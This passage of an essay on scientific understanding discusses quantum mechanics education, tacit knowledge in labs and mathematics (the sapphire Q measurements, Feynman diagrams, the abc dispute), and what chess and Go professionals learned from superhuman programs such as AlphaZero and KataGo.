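Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favorite interpretation was correct. The others thought it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Thirty-six percent said the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a system's state, is real, while 47 percent called it a useful tool and 8 percent said it describes beliefs about experimental results. When asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits in a two-slit screen, 31 percent said yes, 14 percent said no and 48 percent called the question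 meaningless.

Some people who chose the same interpretation gave different answers to the follow-up questions. Renato Renner, a physicist in Zurich, took this to mean that many researchers use quantum mechanics without thinking deeply about what it means. He sees nothing wrong with that and says nobody would have built a quantum computer if everyone were like him.

Fewer than one in ten of the more than 15,000 researchers *Nature* emailed replied. People who care about interpretation were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may understate how many physicists ignore the subject. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a similar variety of views at every career stage, so the disagreement doesn't seem to be fading as older physicists retire.

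### What experts can do beyond calculating

These physicists disagree about what exists, but they predict the same results for nearly any experiment they can perform, and they can often explain those results. For example, they can predict that among the tiny glowing crystals called quantum dots, smaller ones will be bluer. An electron's wave has to fit inside the crystal, so it must be shorter in a smaller crystal. A shorter wave means more energy, and light with more energy is bluer. In the simplest model, halving the crystal's width makes the electron's lowest energy four times as large. This explanation meets de Regt's criterion, and it even uses Schrödinger's picture, which works well for a single electron.

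Defenders of the first view can reply that this only explains one result using others, and does not explain what the wave is or why it gives probabilities. That is true, but Newton could not explain why masses attract each other either, and some of his contemporaries thought that gravity acting across empty space was absurd. Physicists don't usually conclude that he failed to understand the orbits of the planets. The comparison is imperfect because Newton's readers at least agreed that his theory was about bodies with definite positions, while quantum physicists don't agree on anything that basic about their theory.

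Physicists have an explanatory understanding of many results in quantum mechanics, but not of its rules. Beltrami and Klein found familiar structures in which the statements of non-Euclidean geometry are true. Bohm's theory, in which particles follow definite paths, comes closest to doing the same for quantum mechanics. But it also has distant particles influence each other instantly, which makes it a much less familiar structure, and few physicists have adopted it.

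It is less clear whether experts also understand quantum mechanics intuitively. *When physical intuition fails* (2016) notes that physicists develop a strong intuition in training, which lets them solve many problems quickly. But it reports that professors struggled with an unusual introductory problem in some of the ways that students do. That problem was not about quantum mechanics, so the result is weak evidence either way. Physicists' intuition about quantum systems probably also works best on familiar types of problem.

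### What students get wrong after a course

Researchers have tested students far more than experts. Zhu and Singh (2016), in *Surveying students' understanding of quantum mechanics in one spatial dimension*, gave 226 students a multiple-choice test that needed no complicated mathematics. In classes with ordinary teaching, undergraduates averaged 39 percent and graduate students 52 percent, where guessing would give 20 percent. The graduate students' teachers had expected them to do well, but then agreed that many lacked the concepts, even though they did well on the usual exams, which tested calculation. These students evidently had some working mastery without much explanatory understanding.

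In *Validation and Administration of a Conceptual Survey on the Formalism and Postulates*, Marshman and Singh (2020) found similar averages, 37 and 52 percent, using a different test with 464 students. Undergraduates whose courses used research-based tutorials and discussion questions scored 58 percent, compared with 32 percent for other undergraduates. As in Hake's survey of mechanics courses, nobody assigned the teaching methods at random.

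Students often forget that measurement changes the state. Li and Singh (2025), in *Improving student understanding of quantum measurement in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space*, asked students about a particle in a box that has a 2/7 chance of being found with energy E₁ and a 5/7 chance of E₂. A position measurement then finds the particle at some point. The state is now a sharp spike at that point, which combines infinitely many energies, so the old probabilities no longer apply. After ordinary lectures, only 24 percent of students could give the new state, and none could say how to find the new probability of E₁. Many answered 2/7. This is the same mistake as thinking that a photon is still vertically polarized after it passes through a diagonal filter.

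Some students also thought that the particle would eventually return to its original state. The class then worked through 16 multiple-choice questions that targeted such errors and discussed their answers. Afterwards, about two thirds of the students who had got the new state wrong got it right. The study had no comparison class, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the questions and how much from spending more time on the topic.

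Students may also give the expected answer without believing it. *Perspectives in Quantum Physics* (2011) describes interviews with 19 students who had taken a modern physics course. Ten preferred realist views, such as the view that a particle always has a definite position, but only three of them were confident that they were right. Four others said the realist view made intuitive sense to them but they thought a different answer was correct. The student who questioned Mazur about his mechanics test faced the same conflict between intuition and the expected answer.

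### Whether a better notation helps

*Learning quantum properties with informationally redundant external representations* (2025) mentions findings that Dirac's notation helps students connect the mathematics with what happens in experiments. But it may not help beginners. In *Mathematical sense making of quantum phenomena using Dirac notation*, Hennig, Tóth and colleagues (2024) compared 67 secondary school students who learned about photons using a simplified version of the notation with 66 who learned about the same experiments in words alone. They assigned whole classes to the two methods at random. They measured how far students saw their idea of a photon as describing how light works rather than what a photon looks like. Both groups improved, but the group without the notation improved more. A follow-up study found that the material with notation took more mental effort. The students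 were beginners on a short course, so the notation might still have helped them later.

Bob Coecke, a physicist who worked at Oxford, proposes replacing most of the algebra with pictures. In his diagrams, wires stand for quantum systems, and colored dots with legs, called spiders, stand for states and operations. If two spiders of the same color touch, they merge. If two spiders of different colors share two legs, both of those legs disappear. A spider with only two legs and no angle written on it is the same as a wire. Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues (2025), in *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics*, use these rules to reduce a circuit of three quantum gates to one in a few steps. The usual method requires multiplying tables of 64 numbers. Anything one can prove about such circuits with the tables, one can also prove with the pictures. To start, pupils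 only need to know how to add angles.

Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues tested the method on British pupils in 2023 (*Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism*, 2025). They received 734 applications and randomly picked 75 of the eligible applicants. After some dropouts and replacements, 54 pupils aged 16 to 18 finished an eight-week online course, with recorded lectures and an hour of live teaching a week. They then had three weeks to complete a take-home exam adapted from Oxford postgraduate exams.

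The researchers report that 82 percent passed and 48 percent earned a distinction. These figures leave out pupils who failed two easy questions meant to show whether they had engaged with the course. Under the exam's rules, failing those questions meant failing the exam, so it makes more sense to count these pupils as failures. Of all 54 pupils, 36 (67 percent) scored at least the pass mark of 50, and 20 (37 percent) scored high enough for a distinction. That is still impressive for teenagers who mostly knew little or nothing about the subject beforehand.

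What they learned is less clear. Most of the questions tested whether pupils could apply the diagram rules, and the Oxford course the questions came from also uses diagrams. One pupil complained that the third question was about concepts rather than manipulating diagrams, and 42.5 percent called it the hardest. Another wanted to know more about how the diagrams relate to physics. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure how much pupils remembered later. Coecke and Aleks Kissinger, who helped develop the method, marked the exams, but did not know whose they were. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company where many of the researchers worked, paid for the study.

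Coecke had once made the bolder suggestion that pupils using diagrams could outperform their own teachers using ordinary algebra. *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) recalls this suggestion and announces a plan to give the same tasks to pupils and postgraduates. The 2023 trial made neither comparison. In 2026, about 45 teenagers took a five-day course based on the same diagrams at the University of Hertfordshire. Borsten and Pise, who organized the course, write in *Can a 16-year-old really understand quantum teleportation?* that by the end the students could work through a complete example of teleportation, but the organizers had not yet given them an exam.

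In quantum teleportation, Alice transfers the unknown state of one photon to Bob's photon. They start with one photon each from an entangled pair. Alice measures her half of the pair together with the photon whose state she wants to send, which destroys the original state. She tells Bob which of four possible results she got, and he makes the matching adjustment to his photon. His photon now has the original state, although neither of them learns what it is. In the diagrams, one can show this by sliding a box along a bent wire from Alice to Bob.

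In *Making sense of quantum teleportation*, Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and colleagues (2025) looked at how people understand this diagram. They gave two short lessons to 18 Swedish pupils and three trainee physics teachers, then analyzed their discussions and written answers. Some pupils took the sliding box literally. One wrote that the object never stops existing, "only that it is transported through the wire". Others knew that Alice's measurement matters but thought it tells Bob everything about the original state, so he can build a copy. The researchers found the most complete understanding mainly among the trainee teachers, who had already taken a university course in quantum mechanics.

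## What do learners get from experts that texts do not contain?

The Swedish pupils who misunderstood teleportation had a correct diagram in front of them, but they did not know which parts of it to take literally. The trainee teachers generally did better, perhaps only because they had practised more. But many historians and philosophers think students also pick up tacit knowledge from experts, meaning know-how that practitioners pass on without having put it into words.

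The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous by remarking that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers in a curve toward the side she is falling to. For a given tilt, the radius of the curve grows with the square of her speed. At 5 meters per second and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 meters. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

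Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) also describes a medical student learning to diagnose lung disease from X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches, and suspects the experts of making up the rest. After weeks of looking at X-rays while the experts discuss them, the student begins to see the lungs, and then the scars and signs of disease. Physicists can write down the rule a cyclist follows, but radiologists may have no complete rule for reading an X-ray.

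### What students learn from solved problems

The historian Thomas Kuhn applied this idea to scientific concepts. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he noted that physics students often read a chapter, believe they understand it, and then can't solve the problems at the end. He thought students learn what "force" and "mass" mean mainly from solved problems, which he called exemplars, and much less from definitions. With practice, they learn to see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved.

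His example is Newton's second law, f = ma. For a falling body, the force is its weight, mg, so

mg = ma,

and the acceleration is g whatever the mass. For a pendulum of length l, only the part of the weight that acts along the bob's path matters. Write θ for the angle from the vertical and θ″ for the angular acceleration. The law becomes

−mg sin θ = mlθ″.

For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the force pulling the bob back is proportional to its distance from the middle. A one-meter pendulum then takes about two seconds to swing there and back.

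Kuhn's last case is a pair of oscillators that affect each other. Suppose that two equal masses each hang on to a wall by a spring of stiffness k, and that a spring of stiffness c joins them. If they have moved distances x and y to the right, the law gives

mx″ = −kx + c(y − x),

my″ = −ky − c(y − x).

Neither equation can be solved alone, because each contains both x and y. But adding them, and subtracting one from the other, gives

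m(x + y)″ = −k(x + y),

m(x − y)″ = −(k + 2c)(x − y).

Both of these have the same form as the equation for small swings of a pendulum. A student who notices this can treat the pair as two independent oscillators, one for the masses moving together and one for them moving in opposite directions. A student can't tell from f = ma alone to add the equations, or to use only part of a pendulum's weight. Students learn such steps by seeing someone do them and then trying them on other problems.

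Some experimental evidence supports Kuhn. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) asked physics doctoral students and undergraduates to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates put problems about ramps together, while the doctoral students grouped problems that use the same law, such as conservation of energy. But the study of Korean physics students showed that practice with problems is not enough by itself.

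### Lasers and sapphires

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories. In the early 1970s, several British groups were trying to copy the TEA laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. It sends an electrical discharge through gas at about atmospheric pressure. Collins reported in 1974 that no laboratory he studied had built a working one from publications alone. Talking to a go-between who had never built one did not help either, and some groups failed even after talking to people who had. For example, one wire had to be short. Nobody knew this at first, but people who copied the layout of a working laser made the wire short anyway.

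Collins later studied a measurement that took even longer to spread. A crystal's quality factor, Q, measures how slowly its vibrations fade. Physicists wanted materials with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. Collins writes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) that a group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire for about twenty years, while laboratories elsewhere could not get above about 5 × 10⁷. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that rate, a vibration takes about 53 minutes to shrink to 37 percent of its original size with the Moscow group's Q, and less than 7 minutes with the other laboratories' Q.

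To measure Q, physicists hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating with an electric field, and use a laser to track how the vibration fades. Friction in the thread or its clamp makes the vibration fade too soon, so most mistakes make the measured Q too low.

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. The Glasgow group then tried twenty ways of hanging a crystal that Checkhov had left them, but measured no Q higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and said this crystal was not as good as he had thought. They still believed him, because in Glasgow he had correctly predicted which changes would make their readings worse. In June 1999, on another visit and with another crystal,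 they measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result with American sapphire, so the Russians' success had not depended on special crystals.

Checkhov used fine silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and he hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, which was less likely to vibrate at the same frequency as the crystal. He greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some people's skin turned out to be too dry for this. Above all, he was patient: the Glasgow physicists would have accepted a result after several identical readings, but he went on making tiny adjustments for days.

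Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and one of its diagrams showed a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic and could not learn from the book how much fat was enough.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that visits like these can pass on. Experts may keep a trick secret or have no room to print it. They may not realize that other people need to be told something. Some things are easier to show than to describe, such as the right amount of grease. Others, like the short wire in the laser, matter before anyone knows that they do, and can be written down only once the science improves. Finally, people can do some things, such as speak grammatically, without knowing how. It may never be possible to write this knowledge down, although Collins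 notes that some people expect science to explain it too.

In a later book, he used the term "relational" for knowledge that people could write down but haven't, and distinguished it from bodily skills and from the social knowledge that people acquire only by living among others. He found no such social knowledge at issue in the sapphire case, since the physicists in Moscow and Glasgow already had much the same scientific training. The case is good evidence that important knowledge often stays unwritten, but much weaker evidence that some of it cannot be written down.

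### Why theorists need teachers

Andrew Warwick's *Masters of Theory* (2003) shows how much the spread of theoretical physics depended on training at Cambridge in the nineteenth century, even though theorists publish their results in full. Students there prepared for a long series of timed mathematics exams, and the ambitious ones relied on private coaches. The most successful coach, Edward Routh, grouped students of similar ability into small classes, set them problems of increasing difficulty and went through model solutions with them. More than two dozen of his pupils came first in their year.

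Cambridge students practiced a technique called inversion. You choose a sphere of radius R and move every point at distance r from its center to distance R²/r in the same direction. This can turn a problem about electric charge on two touching spheres into a much easier one about two parallel planes. Around 1909 Ebenezer Cunningham and Harry Bateman, who had both come top in Cambridge's mathematics exams, extended inversion to three dimensions of space and one of time. They showed that it turns solutions of Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism into new solutions. The transformations in Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity belong to the same family.

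Cunningham did not think Einstein had got rid of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Warwick argues that Cunningham and Bateman read relativity as an addition to the electrical theory they had learned at Cambridge. They had Einstein's paper, as physicists in Germany did, but their training led them to use it differently.

Feynman diagrams had a similar history. When two electrons repel each other, they exchange photons, and physicists have to add up contributions from every possible exchange. Richard Feynman drew each possibility with straight lines for electrons and wavy lines for photons, and gave rules for turning the drawing into a formula. Every junction contributes a factor of e, the electron's charge, and in suitable units e² is about 1/137. An exchange of one photon has two junctions, so its factor is e². Two photons can be exchanged in nine ways, each with a factor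 of e⁴, so these contributions are much smaller. Physicists can therefore leave out exchanges of more than a few photons, and the drawings help them avoid missing any of the contributions they need.

Hardly anyone understood Feynman's diagrams when he presented them to leading theorists in 1948. Kaiser reports in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* that even Hans Bethe, an expert on the subject and Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, repeatedly asked Feynman for coaching. Freeman Dyson, who had spent months talking with Feynman, soon published step-by-step instructions. He also taught the method in person at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he and 11 other young theorists shared an office for much of that fall. These postdocs then took jobs around the country and trained their own students.

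Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used Feynman diagrams in the main American physics journal. Kaiser found that all but two had learned from Dyson, from someone in the chain of people he had taught, or directly from Feynman. One of Dyson's first converts told a student at the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody used the diagrams, to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school. Physicists without such contacts may also have had less reason to use the diagrams, so the pattern doesn't prove they couldn't learn them. But Dyson's written instructions were in every physics library, and they clearly weren't enough to get most physicists to start using the diagrams.

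Physicists who learned the diagrams soon put them to new uses. Fewer than a fifth of the articles used them for the calculations Feynman had designed them for. More than half were about nuclear particles, for which the number that replaces 1/137 is between 7 and 57. More complicated diagrams then contribute more, not less, so the approximation fails. In 1951, Feynman warned a colleague not to believe such calculations. Many physicists kept drawing the diagrams anyway, and some drew them as pictures of collisions. Students at Columbia followed Dyson's rules, while a group at Berkeley tried to use the diagrams to replace the theory from which he had derived them. Kaiser says that, with practice, one can guess from physicists' diagrams where they trained.

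### How Thurston emptied a field

William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians need to learn one another's ways of thinking as well as read their proofs. Proofs usually leave out these ways of thinking, even though they are supposed to contain everything a reader needs. Thurston thought specialists could use gestures and sketches to explain to each other in minutes an idea that takes many pages to write up formally. Terence Tao has raised a similar concern about what AI-written proofs leave out.

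Early in his career, Thurston worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly solved several major problems and published the proofs in the usual terse style. Within a few years, most people had left the field, and some mathematicians were advising students to stay away because Thurston was solving all its open problems. He believed plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to read without his background, and others saw little left to do.

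Thurston changed his approach when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. Many of these have the geometry of Lobachevsky and Bolyai, which few specialists knew well at the time. He spent much of his effort on lecture notes, examples and conversations, and left some theorems for others to prove. This time the field grew. He concluded that other mathematicians had wanted his way of thinking more than his proof of any particular theorem.

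Thurston was describing his own career, and the two fields differed in other ways, so this is suggestive evidence at best. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget he was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had called his work on three-dimensional spaces a great insight but criticized him for never publishing a full proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praised his essay but said he had avoided their main concern, the need for a reliable written record. That concern is reasonable, since someone who can't talk to Thurston has only the record.

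### The abc dispute

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist in Kyoto, posted four papers on his website, about 500 pages long, that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, d is 2 × 3 × 5 × 11 = 330. Sometimes d is smaller, as in 3 + 125 = 128, where it is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that for any power above 1, such as 1.01, c is larger than d raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

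Mochizuki wrote the papers in his own mathematical language, which almost nobody else could read. Within months, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil complained in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that anyone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing other people. Specialists studied the theory at a workshop in Oxford in 2015 but did not make a breakthrough.

The dispute is over one step in the third paper, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki's argument concerns the height h of a curve, a number that measures how complicated the curve is. Roughly, he compares h with Nh for a large number N and claims that they differ by at most a small error E. If so, (N − 1)h is at most E, so h can't be large, and the conjecture follows. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in 2018 and concluded that a consistent comparison makes the error so large that the inequality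 is useless. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory.

In 2020 a journal accepted the papers. Mochizuki is its editor in chief (Yirka, 2020, *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published*), but the journal said he took no part in the decision. The acceptance changed few minds. Kirti Joshi, an American mathematician, says the proof had a gap and he has repaired it. Both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with him, according to Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*.

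The most serious recent attempt to settle the matter is Project LANA, which aims to translate the theory into the proof-checking language Lean. Its members include Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, who spent more than a year explaining the theory to the others. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), he acknowledges that many of them still feel an insurmountable wall at the disputed step. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the members were still suspending judgment, unable to tell whether the proof had a gap or they had not understood it deeply enough.

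Mochizuki maintains that the logic of the step is simple. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he describes Lean mainly as a way to communicate this to other mathematicians. His group had outlined the last part of the step in Lean, but the outline was not ready for release. A complete version that anyone could run would settle whether the theorem is true. Failure to produce one would settle less because, as Timothy Chow observes in a comment on Woit's post, no computer check can show that someone who claims to have a proof does not have one.

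If the proof has a gap, the LANA mathematicians failed to learn the step because there was no valid argument to learn. If it is correct, more than a year of personal teaching was not enough for a group of willing experts. For a long time, the physicists in Glasgow also had to take a colleague's word, but eventually they had a crystal that rang for long enough.

### Whether books are enough

People do also learn difficult subjects from books. Oliver Heaviside left school at 16, taught himself from Maxwell's treatise on electricity, and rewrote the theory as the four equations that physicists use today. Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed thousands of results with hardly any proofs. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently measured a high Q in sapphire. Most physics students now meet Feynman diagrams in textbooks.

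The philosopher Stephen Turner raises a more basic worry, questioning whether a historian could show that a student received the same tacit knowledge the teacher had if nobody can put that knowledge into words. Visits to experts also give people confidence, motivation and quick corrections, and any of these might explain why the visits succeed.

These objections count against the claim that experts pass on something that can never be written, but they don't count much against the claim that contact with experts makes learning faster and broader. The Cold War cut a few Soviet physicists off from Western users of Feynman diagrams, so they learned the diagrams from publications alone. According to Kaiser, they learned one way of calculating with them but not the more improvised uses that spread among people in contact with one another. Ramanujan made brilliant discoveries on his own, but some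 of his claims about prime numbers were wrong, partly because he didn't know the calculus of complex numbers. He learned more about proof from G. H. Hardy in Cambridge.

Textbooks also tend to appear after people have taught the subject in person for a while and learned what beginners need to be told. One of the first textbooks on Feynman diagrams, published in 1955, had a co-author who had learned the method from Dyson. Collins thinks research papers could provide some of this information earlier if scientists reported how hard a result was to get. For example, they might write that their first success took 17 months and 165 attempts, so that other groups would know not to give up after three weeks.

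## What have people learned from game-playing machines?

Chess and Go programs now play far better than any person, and anyone with a laptop can look up the move a program would play in any position. Most of these programs give no reasons, so players have to work out for themselves why a move is good. The Glasgow physicists had more help, because they could ask their Russian colleague questions. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the five-time world chess champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks people can still disagree with the programs but have lost the ability to explain why.

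Games are still the best place to look for human learning from machines, because the records go back decades and a program can grade every move. Based on these records, people almost certainly play better moves now. It is harder to say how well they understand why the moves are better, since few studies have tested this.

### How to find a concept nobody has named

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. For each position, its neural network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore possible continuations and choose a move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched this network for concepts that chess players lack. They could not start by collecting examples of a concept, as one would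 for "beak", because they did not know what they were looking for.

They compared lines of play instead. When the search prefers one line to another, the reason may be that the preferred line has more of some concept. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a rejected line. The researchers looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

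If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. The layer they mainly used has 16,384 units, so many directions would pass a single comparison. They therefore added rejected lines that branch off later in the game. Among the directions that passed every comparison, they chose the one whose entries' absolute values have the smallest sum. Most of its entries are usually zero.

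They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This steered the search toward concepts the program had learned late. They also tried the method on themes that chess players already have names for. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly along the direction for a theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use these directions in choosing its moves.

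Many of the directions were useless for teaching. Some applied to a single position, and others captured only what every good player knows. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions that best illustrate the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, so the grandmasters later saw only concepts that a machine had learned.

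The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network. They then tried to approximate each concept's direction using the main directions from each set. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the better approximation. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

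However, the novelty filter compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in human games. Passing the filter is therefore better evidence that people rarely use an idea than that they have never thought of it.

### Four grandmasters

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions, counting women's and blitz titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided. Then they studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as right only if it was AlphaZero's move.

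Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which fit 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth.

| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |

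Together the four players went from 13 right out of 52 to 24. Luck would rarely produce a gain that large, but almost half of it comes from the player who started at zero. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19, which could easily be chance.

The study also reports no control group. Every player had seen AlphaZero's lines before trying the second set of puzzles, so they may have done better on it only because it was easier, and Schut and colleagues say that the difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something more general, for instance that the right answer in this test tends to be a slow, odd-looking move. One could check this by having some players study random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did this with the student network, which learned much less from random positions, but not with people. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and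 the result a proof of concept, which seems about right.

A grandmaster apparently did learn one concept, which involves improving your own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to another square, provoking Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's position, and then moved it to the natural square. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, though the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained how White could attack the advanced pawn.

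This player missed all four puzzles on the concept, then found AlphaZero's move in two of the four new ones. In one of these, a bishop move drove Black's rook to a passive square before White began an attack on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues concede that people already knew about provoking pawn moves with a bishop, but they think the planned queen sacrifice may be new.

Another concept, which puts space and active pieces ahead of material (the total value of the pieces on the board), gave more trouble. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster found the right move but not the queen maneuver that followed it in AlphaZero's line. In a later puzzle, White was behind in material and AlphaZero advanced a pawn at the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black's rook could then protect the extra material. In AlphaZero's line, the rook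 protects the material but ends up badly placed while White's pawn keeps advancing.

In the final phase, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies. If so, the grandmasters were much like students who have learned Newton's laws but still feel that the truck must push harder.

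However, players may sometimes be wise not to copy AlphaZero. The program looks for the best move against a perfect opponent and can calculate its way through a complicated defense. A person who can't do that may score better with a safer move. This is one reason testing whether players choose AlphaZero's moves is a poor substitute for testing whether they win more games.

The grandmasters' comments show that they could explain individual moves once they had seen what came next, but the study did not test whether they could state the concept that connects the puzzles. The descriptions of the concepts given here are Schut and colleagues' interpretations of the examples, since AlphaZero supplies only a direction and a set of positions.

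### Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Professionals first had the chance to study with a Go program stronger than themselves in February 2017, when Leela, a program anyone could download, was updated. They aren't allowed to use such programs during tournament games, so they have to learn from them beforehand.

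In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare a player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of the moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

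Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at the years from 2015 to 2019. They graded the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games, 749,190 moves in all. Before Leela, each move lowered a player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points on average, compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5 percent. Players also made about a third fewer serious errors.

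Every professional could download Leela, so there is no clean control group here either. But several comparisons suggest that the programs caused the improvement. Players under 27, who probably took to the new programs more readily, improved more than older ones. Players from China and South Korea improved more than players from Japan, where professionals had less exposure to the programs. Players did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below professional strength, so having a computer to practice against was not enough. It is hard to think of another explanation for all three findings.

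### Memorized moves or understood ideas

A professional could get much of this benefit by memorizing the program's openings. Choi and colleagues found that after 2017, players' moves matched the program's first choice more often. The gains also came mostly early in the game, where preparation helps most. Younger players' extra improvement over older ones averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. The extra gain from the first 30 moves alone would produce an average of 0.034 over 180 moves, so roughly two thirds of the total came in the opening.

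*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, found further signs of memorization in about 15 million moves from 2003 to 2021. It examined the standard patterns that Go players use in the corners of the board, defined as the first eight alternating moves there. Before 2017, the four most popular patterns accounted for 8 to 13 percent of those played in any year. Afterwards, the top four's share rose to as much as 37 percent. The most popular pattern of the new era had almost never appeared before, but it soon accounted for 18.7 percent of the patterns played. Professionals also spent less time on these patterns during games and saved it for later, less predictable positions.

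The best players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their choices, and only very strong players can work out the reasons and know how to continue. That is plausible, but the best players may just study harder. In the earlier study, weaker professionals improved their moves slightly more than the top ones did, so adopting more of the programs' patterns doesn't necessarily mean benefiting more from them.

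Shin and colleagues tested the memorization explanation. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and even these moves got better after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence never seen before. Players also got better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorized sequence would no longer apply.

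None of these tests is conclusive. The programs show players several good moves, so someone who memorized the second-best one would count as differing from KataGo. Many players also studied with other programs, which may have ranked moves differently. And a position that is new as a whole can still contain a familiar corner, where a memorized pattern works. Still, it would take an implausible amount of memorization to explain all the results. Professionals probably memorized a set of openings and also changed their general judgment about which moves are worth considering.

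Players became better at innovating, which supports this. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made the sequence new. Before superhuman programs, such moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they were only about 0.09 points worse. Players also left known sequences earlier. This result held even when the researchers treated 600,000 moves from games the program played against itself as already known.

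Shin and colleagues looked at the sequence of moves on the whole board and found more novelty, while Choi and colleagues counted patterns in the corners and found less diversity. Both can be true because players can combine a few fashionable corner patterns in many ways, and soon reach a position that nobody has had before.

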